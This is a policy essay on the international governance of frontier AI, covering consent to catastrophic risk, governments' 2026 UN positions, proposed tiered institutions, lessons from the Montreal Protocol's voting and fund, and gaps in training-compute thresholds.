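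Someone who wants to do something risky near other people can usually ask for their agreement or promise to pay for any harm. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) when such a promise makes it acceptable to put others at risk. A promise to pay cannot make the risk acceptable if the harm is death, because the victims cannot be paid. In a large disaster, even the survivors might get nothing. If an AI catastrophe killed 100 million people and their families were owed $1 million each, the total would be $100 trillion, about fifty times the $2 trillion valuation in Anthropic's leaked prospectus.

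A developer could compensate people in advance for the risk, perhaps with free medical AI, but somebody would have to decide whether the compensation was fair. The people facing the risk have the best claim to decide. A catastrophe that nobody could escape would threaten everyone about equally, so by this argument a person in Malawi has as strong a claim as a person in California.

People can reasonably claim that they should be asked how much risk is acceptable and that their answers should affect the decision, but they can't each claim a veto. Some people would refuse any risk at all, while someone with an incurable cancer might refuse any delay in medical research. If each person's refusal were final, governments could neither permit frontier AI nor stop it.

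One objection to consulting people first is that the delay may lead to deaths. If frontier AI carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, a year's delay in adopting a rule that would remove the danger would mean 83 million deaths on average. This is a good reason to adopt an emergency rule before any consultation, but not to leave people out altogether, because consultation is not what is holding up a limit on training. The United States and China have not agreed on one, though they could do so without asking anyone else.

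Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, argues in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that people deserve a say even in what others protect them from. Her proposal takes the shortage of time into account. AI chatbots would first question huge numbers of people and draft a statement of principles within months. People would then revise the draft in online discussions, and citizens' assemblies could replace it if there was time. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in a week, which shows that the first step can be fast.

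But its users are a self-selected group, and people who are offline could not take part. Landemore also acknowledges that AI models may impose unusual values on what people tell them. The Economist compared 25 models with a survey of 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. The companies would also be running a consultation about their own regulation. A quick survey of this kind could inform a decision about acceptable risk but could hardly authorize one.

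Another reply is that a protective rule is not an imposition. If Washington and Beijing limit training, they make a family in Malawi safer, so the family has no grounds for complaint. That is true of a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, as long as the ban doesn't also block ordinary medicine. A limit on training is different because it also permits whatever falls below the limit. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent without a rule, 3 percent with a loose rule and 1 percent with a strict one. Two governments that choose the loose rule make everyone safer. But they also decide for 8.3 billion people that its benefits are worth an extra 2 percentage points of risk, or 166 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

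Trustees might speak for people who have no seat. A panel of scientists could estimate the danger, and a UN official could argue for the interests of countries outside the talks. This is probably the best arrangement for people not yet born. For people alive today, a trustee would know that nearly all of them want to avoid an engineered pandemic, but not how much risk they would accept for better medicine or faster growth. Governments disagree about how much risk to accept, so a trustee who guessed their views instead of asking would get some of them wrong.

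### Whether more members would mean stricter rules

Governments' statements at the UN in September 2026 only partly support the idea that people outside the frontier want the strictest rules. One might expect them to, because they share the danger but receive little of the profit.

On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories include leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators, and shared reports of serious incidents, but they do not ask for a limit on training. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

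None of the 20 countries clearly hosts a developer at the frontier, and the signatories include the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. But 11 are European, and the 20 together have only about 6 percent of the world's people and a tenth of the votes in the General Assembly. The United States, China and India were not among the first signatories. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one more country had joined by the next day.

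Türkiye's foreign minister signed the appeal. The next day, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan went further, telling the General Assembly that a common legal framework was long overdue and asking for a UN convention on AI.

Other governments outside the frontier wanted less regulation. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, rejected "paranoia" about AI. He accepted that people could use it to wage war but stressed what it could do for health care, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate AI agents. Mia Mottley of Barbados took the opposite side on liability, answering yes when an interviewer asked whether a frontier company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Giving Argentina and Barbados a vote would not settle whether the rules became stricter or looser.

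India wants each nation to be free to develop its own models. A limit on training could eventually restrict Indian companies, so India may be protecting its future as a capability holder as well as its present access to AI. Many governments are now paying for their own computing power and models. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) notes that many observers fear this will make international coordination harder.

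Of the eleven governments whose statements Jahangir and Hendrix collected, only Türkiye's government asked for a new treaty. Most of the others emphasized access to AI, a larger role in making the rules or freedom to set their own. These statements are a small selection from more than 120 speeches that mentioned AI, and a line in a speech does not commit a government to vote that way. Some positions may change as officials learn more. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI.

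Governments and companies made the autumn's most detailed safety commitments voluntarily. On 9 November, nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), reproduced on the Dutch government's website. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the leaders of France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The developers promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The governments recognized a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when it crosses borders.

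The declaration has its own weaknesses. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. Still, demanding rules are easier to write when governments that dislike them can stay away. A universal body has to include those governments, and a body of capability holders may have one of them as its most powerful member.

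### Why some states fear missing out more than catastrophe

A government can take catastrophic risk seriously and still have good reason to oppose a strict rule. Suppose a limit on training removes a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, but delays better medical AI by five years. Over those five years, the AI would have lowered each person's chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points in a rich country and by 1 point in a poor country with few doctors, so the limit would reduce the overall risk of death in the rich country but raise it in the poor one.

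| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death removed by the limit | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Risk of death added by five years' delay | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Net effect on a person's chance of surviving | +0.4 points | −0.5 points |

Both countries have the same stake in preventing the catastrophe, but only the rich country gains from the limit. If the limit removed a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, both would gain. Nigeria and Norway could therefore disagree because they have different health systems, different estimates of the danger, or both.

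The example assumes that the poor country would get the medical AI, which is far from certain. Guterres warned in February that without investment many countries would be "logged out of the AI age". In the United Nations text of his remarks, he proposed a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, which is less than 50 cents for each person living there.

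If existing models could provide most of the medical gains, the poor country would lose little from a limit on further training, as long as it could afford to run those models. It could lose much more from controls on chips or published weights. A universal body might therefore be stricter than the capability holders about what American and Chinese companies may train, but less willing to restrict what everyone else can use.

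A single poor country also has little influence over catastrophic risk. If Nigeria gave up advanced AI altogether, it would lose the benefits and hardly reduce the risk. Its leaders can do much more about access, so it makes sense that they talk more about access.

Bąk and colleagues give another explanation for Asia's lack of attention to catastrophic risk. Policymakers there are busy keeping up with foreign AI systems that arrive before the region has the means to evaluate them. Bąk and colleagues still want the UN's Global Dialogue to set up a permanent group on catastrophic risk, with members from every region and the power to commission independent technical assessments. Governments could then help decide what counts as a dangerous capability before the frontier companies decide for them.

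The Bridgetown summit combined the two concerns. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country basic computing power. Small pools would be of little use for training a frontier model, but they could run existing ones.

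### What outsiders can add to enforcement

States outside the frontier can help enforce a rule even if they could never break it themselves, for example by hosting monitoring stations or inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories in 89 countries, most of which have never had nuclear weapons. Stations in neighbouring countries can detect the tremors from an underground explosion. A training run in Malaysia would produce no such tremors, so inspectors would need the Malaysian government to let them into the data centre. Under an agreement between the United States and China alone, inspectors could not verify what happened in data centres elsewhere.

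Outsiders can also refuse to become havens. If a treaty banned a kind of training in the United States and China, companies might look for a government that would host it. Milei's offer of tax breaks and limited liability would attract them, although he has not offered to host anything dangerous. A government has little reason to turn away a large investment because of a rule that others wrote. It might be more willing to turn the investment away if it had helped write the rule, but for AI that is only a plausible guess. Money or access to chips might persuade it just as well.

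The third contribution is market access. Mottley wants the buyer's power to switch off a model to be "a condition of the sale", and French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to enter markets. Barbados has too few customers to insist on such terms alone. Suppose independent testing costs a developer $200 million a year. If only Barbados demands it, and the developer earns $5 million there, the developer will leave. If 40 countries where it earns a total of $4 billion make the same demand, it will probably pay for the tests.

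Forty countries could use market access this way without including the United States or China, which makes it the outsiders' most independent form of power. A ban would hurt them too if their hospitals had come to rely on the model. Market access also gives them power only over products that a company wants to sell. They can't use it to stop a developer from running a model only for its own researchers, like the models that found the weaknesses in internet cryptography.

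## Universal voice with heavier obligations on frontier AI

If forty countries required independent testing before AI models could be sold, they would soon have to decide whose tests to trust. Kenya's regulator could not re-examine every model that an American or Chinese regulator had already passed. Several researchers have designed tiered institutions for this sort of problem that try to satisfy both membership principles. In these designs, states without frontier developers are heard and sometimes vote, while the states and companies that build frontier models take on most of the duties.

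### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Members would agree on minimum safety standards, and each government would write them into national law and license its own developers and data centres. The organization would then check whether each country's laws met the standards and whether its regulator could enforce them.

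Members would penalize uncertified countries through trade. They would refuse to import any product with AI from such a country in its supply chain, and they could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. ICAO sets safety standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar airlines from countries that do not meet them.

Trager and colleagues also suggest that a country should have to adopt these trade restrictions to get its own certificate. Otherwise each government might leave the cost of punishing rule-breakers to the others. Under this condition, a government that didn't enforce the rules would lose access to the members' markets. But the condition would make the agreement harder to launch, and if one large market left, the others might drop the condition or abandon the agreement.

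Every member would accept the same standards, but Malawi would have almost nothing to license. If Malawian companies did need licenses, Malawi could ask the organization to monitor them, which would be cheaper than building its own agency. The United States would inspect American companies itself, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn how those companies' models work.

The organization's board would include frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society. Trager and colleagues consider reserving seats for the most advanced states, as the IAEA does, but leave the voting rule open.

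### Chips for states that accept inspection

Drawing on the nuclear regime, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards for frontier training, monitor the companies and data centres that do it, and help other countries share the benefits. Monitoring could start by checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised. Inspectors might eventually enter the largest data centres.

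A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to cooperate, because its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. These chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, and six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) could provide enough reports to start a registry of them. A state could not rely on a stockpile for long, because newer chips would soon outclass it.

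The agreement needs only the United States and the four other governments outside China that control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency, but he points out that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips, which existing American controls do not.

That is an advantage only if Washington would sell its best chips to a rival that passed inspection. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient, because governments have other reasons to refuse. A country that accepted every duty and still got no chips would have little reason to keep complying.

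### A core track and a UN roadmap

Before the Paris summit of February 2025, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting the AI summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its 16 likely members include the United States, China, India and the European Union, and leading AI companies could attend as observers. Track 2 would bring in more countries to discuss how AI can serve the public.

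The wider track would have little power. The host or a committee of Track 1 members would choose whom to invite. Track 1 members would set their own agenda and choose each host from among themselves. Hosting would rotate between regions, but the likely Track 1 list has no African or Latin American member, so those regions could not host unless the list changed.

Some countries would lose influence they already have. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI in 2023. Under the new plan, Kenya would probably join the discussion of how AI could help its hospitals but not the discussion of how attackers could use AI against them.

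Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, start with all UN members. They would use the Global Dialogue to negotiate a single roadmap over 24 months, with annexes on six subjects:

- testing frontier models
- protecting public information
- access to computing power and data
- governments' own use of AI
- making national rules compatible
- coordinating the many AI bodies

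Companies, scientists and civil society would contribute at every stage, but governments would negotiate the text and submit it to the General Assembly. Combining access and testing in one package might help, because countries that mainly want computing power would have a reason to support the testing rules. The plan is already behind schedule. Camelli and de Mooij wanted the July 2026 meeting to settle the roadmap's outline, but it produced a summary of four broad areas of agreement.

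| Design | Who speaks | Who decides | Who must comply | What triggers a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | All UN members and outside groups, while the body is being designed | A mixed board, with no fixed voting rule | States that want certification, and their companies | For example, training above 10²⁴ operations or a data centre with over 1,000 advanced chips |
| Velasco and colleagues | Track 1 members, companies and invited countries | Track 1 members | Nobody legally; Track 1 makes political commitments | None |
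| Belfield | Members of the agency | No fixed voting rule | Members, and states that want many advanced chips | Training above about 10²⁶ operations, or large chip imports |
| Camelli and de Mooij | All UN members and outside groups | Governments | Governments, and companies through national rules | Risk categories and disclosure thresholds still to be drafted |

Trager et al. and Belfield propose the strongest penalties but leave open who would vote on using them. Camelli and de Mooij are clearer about who decides, but their roadmap has no comparable penalty. The Montreal Protocol shows that one treaty can have both strong penalties and a vote for every member.

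### How the Montreal Protocol brought everyone in

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The best known were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals, so a fairly small group of heavy users could bring it into force. Today it has 198 parties, including every UN member.

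Article 5 of the treaty, reproduced in NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the originally controlled chemicals per person each year. Industrial countries had to end most CFC production by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

From 1 January 1990, parties to the treaty had to ban imports of the original chemicals from non-parties, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*. But they could exempt a non-party that fully complied with the rules, so the ban penalized countries more for their conduct than for refusing to sign.

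A fund created in 1990 pays developing countries' costs. Its committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. The parties gave it $965 million for 2024 to 2026, which IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* calls its largest replenishment ever. A technical panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that governments approved $695 million in November. That figure may be a misprint for the earlier $965 million, but either sum would be below the panel's lowest estimate.

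The fund probably mattered as much as the trade limits. China joined only in 1991 and India in 1992, after the other parties had agreed to pay. The trade bans were also starting then, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The parties have since eliminated nearly all production of the original chemicals. In 2016 they extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production peaked in 2023. The fund approved first-stage plans in 91 developing countries for $174.5 million, an average of about $1.9 million per country.

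An AI treaty could copy much of this. Every state could join, and states without frontier developers could have three years to set up a regulator, paid for by the fund. If 130 countries each needed an office costing $2 million a year, they would cost $780 million over three years, less than the ozone fund's last confirmed budget. A state would lose its extra time as soon as a company started a frontier training run on its territory.

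The extra time should not cover the release of untested models, though. Ten more years of CFC use in a poor country slightly worsened a slow-moving problem, but one dangerous release might cause a disaster.

China still counts as a developing country under the Protocol, which shows how long a country can stay in a category. SilverLining's *Updates from 35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (MOP35)* (2023) notes an American proposal to reclassify it, which would have sped up China's cuts and ended its access to the fund. The parties did not adopt the proposal. An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by tying the extra time to a measurable fact, such as the size of the largest training run in the country.

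### Double majorities and the American veto

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects mainly in developing countries, has a voting rule meant to protect both donors and recipients. Its Council normally works by consensus. In a formal vote, a proposal passes only if its supporters make up at least 60 percent of the participants and have given at least 60 percent of the contributions, so neither donors nor recipients can pass a proposal alone.

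For AI, shares of frontier compute could replace contributions. A proposal would need support from at least 116 of the 193 UN members, together holding at least 60 percent of the world's frontier compute.

Any state with more than 40 percent of the compute would then have a veto, because all the others together would have less than 60 percent. No single GEF donor has that large a share, but by the UN scientific panel's figures, the United States has 75 percent of the compute, China has 15 percent, and everyone else has 10 percent.

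| States in favour | Share of states | Share of compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the United States | 99% | 25% | Fails |
| All except China | 99% | 85% | Passes |
| United States, China and 100 others | 53% | At least 90% | Fails |
| United States and 115 others, without China | 60% | At least 75% | Passes |

The compute test gives China no power. The United States passes it alone, and no group of states can pass it without the United States, so China's 15 percent never changes the result. China would be unlikely to join a body on those terms.

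Negotiators could give China a veto by raising the compute requirement to 88 percent, since the other states would have only 85 percent without it. But Epoch AI's October estimate puts China's share at about 10 percent and that of the rest of the world outside the United States at about 18. With those shares, China could not block a proposal alone under the same requirement, but the smaller holders could block one together.

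The Montreal Protocol once had a rule like this. Under the 1987 text, a vote to tighten the limits needed support from two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of total consumption. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption test with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries. The parties have rarely had to consider either rule. In July 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, an official warned that a contest for one committee seat might force the treaty's first vote.

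Requiring separate majorities from two groups would suit AI better than weighting votes by compute. Suppose one group contained the six governments that host frontier developers or control chip chokepoints, and the other contained everyone else. A proposal would need votes from four of the six, so neither the United States nor China could block it alone. If the first group contained only those two countries, both would have to agree. Negotiators could tell who had a veto by looking at the membership list, without estimating anyone's compute.

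### A hearing that nobody has to answer

Countries with a voice but no vote may have very little influence. Velasco and colleagues warn that steering committees can fail when their non-governmental members are token participants. Countries in their own Track 2 could become token participants too, because they would have no formal way to change a Track 1 decision.

A double majority gives these countries real power. Any 78 states could block a proposal, so the African group and the Latin American and Caribbean group, with 87 UN members between them, could stop a rule that the United States and China wrote for their own benefit. But this power only lets them stop proposals. If the United States opposes any limit on training, the other 192 states can all vote for one and still not get it.

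Developing countries could bargain over the Montreal Protocol because China and India might have built large CFC industries if they had stayed out. Most countries can't make a comparable threat over AI, though they can refuse to buy a model or host a data centre.

States without a vote on training limits could still have rights that make them harder to ignore. If 60 states asked for a stricter limit, for example, the capability holders might have to publish a reply within 60 days and say how much extra risk they were accepting. They could still refuse, but other governments and the press would have their reasons in writing. The outside states should have a vote, not just a right to a reply, on rules that bind them, such as inspections of Malaysian data centres.

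### If Washington or Beijing stays out

The United States, the strongest state, joined the Montreal Protocol willingly. It had banned most spray cans containing CFCs in 1978 and wanted an international agreement. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, supported international limits before the treaty was signed and could expect to sell substitutes. By contrast, no AI company has a safer product ready that would earn as much as its next frontier model.

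Trade penalties work best against countries that need the members more than the members need them. Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that blacklists countries with weak controls on money laundering. In 2025 its blacklist contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. An AI organization might refuse a certificate to a small country just as readily, but if it refused one to the United States, its members would have to give up American models.

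The offers to China and the United States are also hard to reconcile. China would gain most from access to chips, which the United States still restricts. The United States would gain most from binding limits on Chinese developers, but it opposes global governance of AI. Certification by national regulators might be the easiest version for both to accept, because neither would have to let the other's inspectors into its laboratories.

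Other states wouldn't have to wait for the two powers. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller group and adding members. A group without either power could still share incident reports, pay for regulators and agree on tests for models sold in its markets, but the tests wouldn't cover models that companies use only internally.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ training operations as an example of a threshold above which a licence might be necessary. Belfield uses 10²⁶, a hundred times more. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 would be above the lower threshold and far below the higher one.

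Belfield expects the threshold to rise as frontier models grow, so that the rules affect only a few companies. This makes sense if the purpose is to examine the most capable models first. But a threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as training methods improve. Trager and colleagues accept that theirs would need adjusting.

Data-centre rules have a similar gap. In Trager and colleagues' example, an operator needs a licence if it has more than 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre with exactly 1,000 would be exempt, but if each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. The developer would still need its own licence, but there would be no licensed operator to report the run.

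Compute does have one advantage over other triggers. As Belfield explains, governments can count the chips before training, but they often learn what a model can do only after the company has trained or even released it. A treaty could therefore combine triggers, requiring advance notice of large training runs and full testing before release for any model that did well on a short test of dangerous skills, however little compute it had used. If developers released 1,000 models a year that were worth checking, and each short test cost $20,000, the total would be $20 million a year, which a fund could easily pay.

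Developers who hide their models would escape the short test. The Montreal Protocol's parties faced a similar problem when scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted. A small model can stay hidden until someone uses it, so the duty to report an AI incident should apply to every state and company, whatever the model's size.
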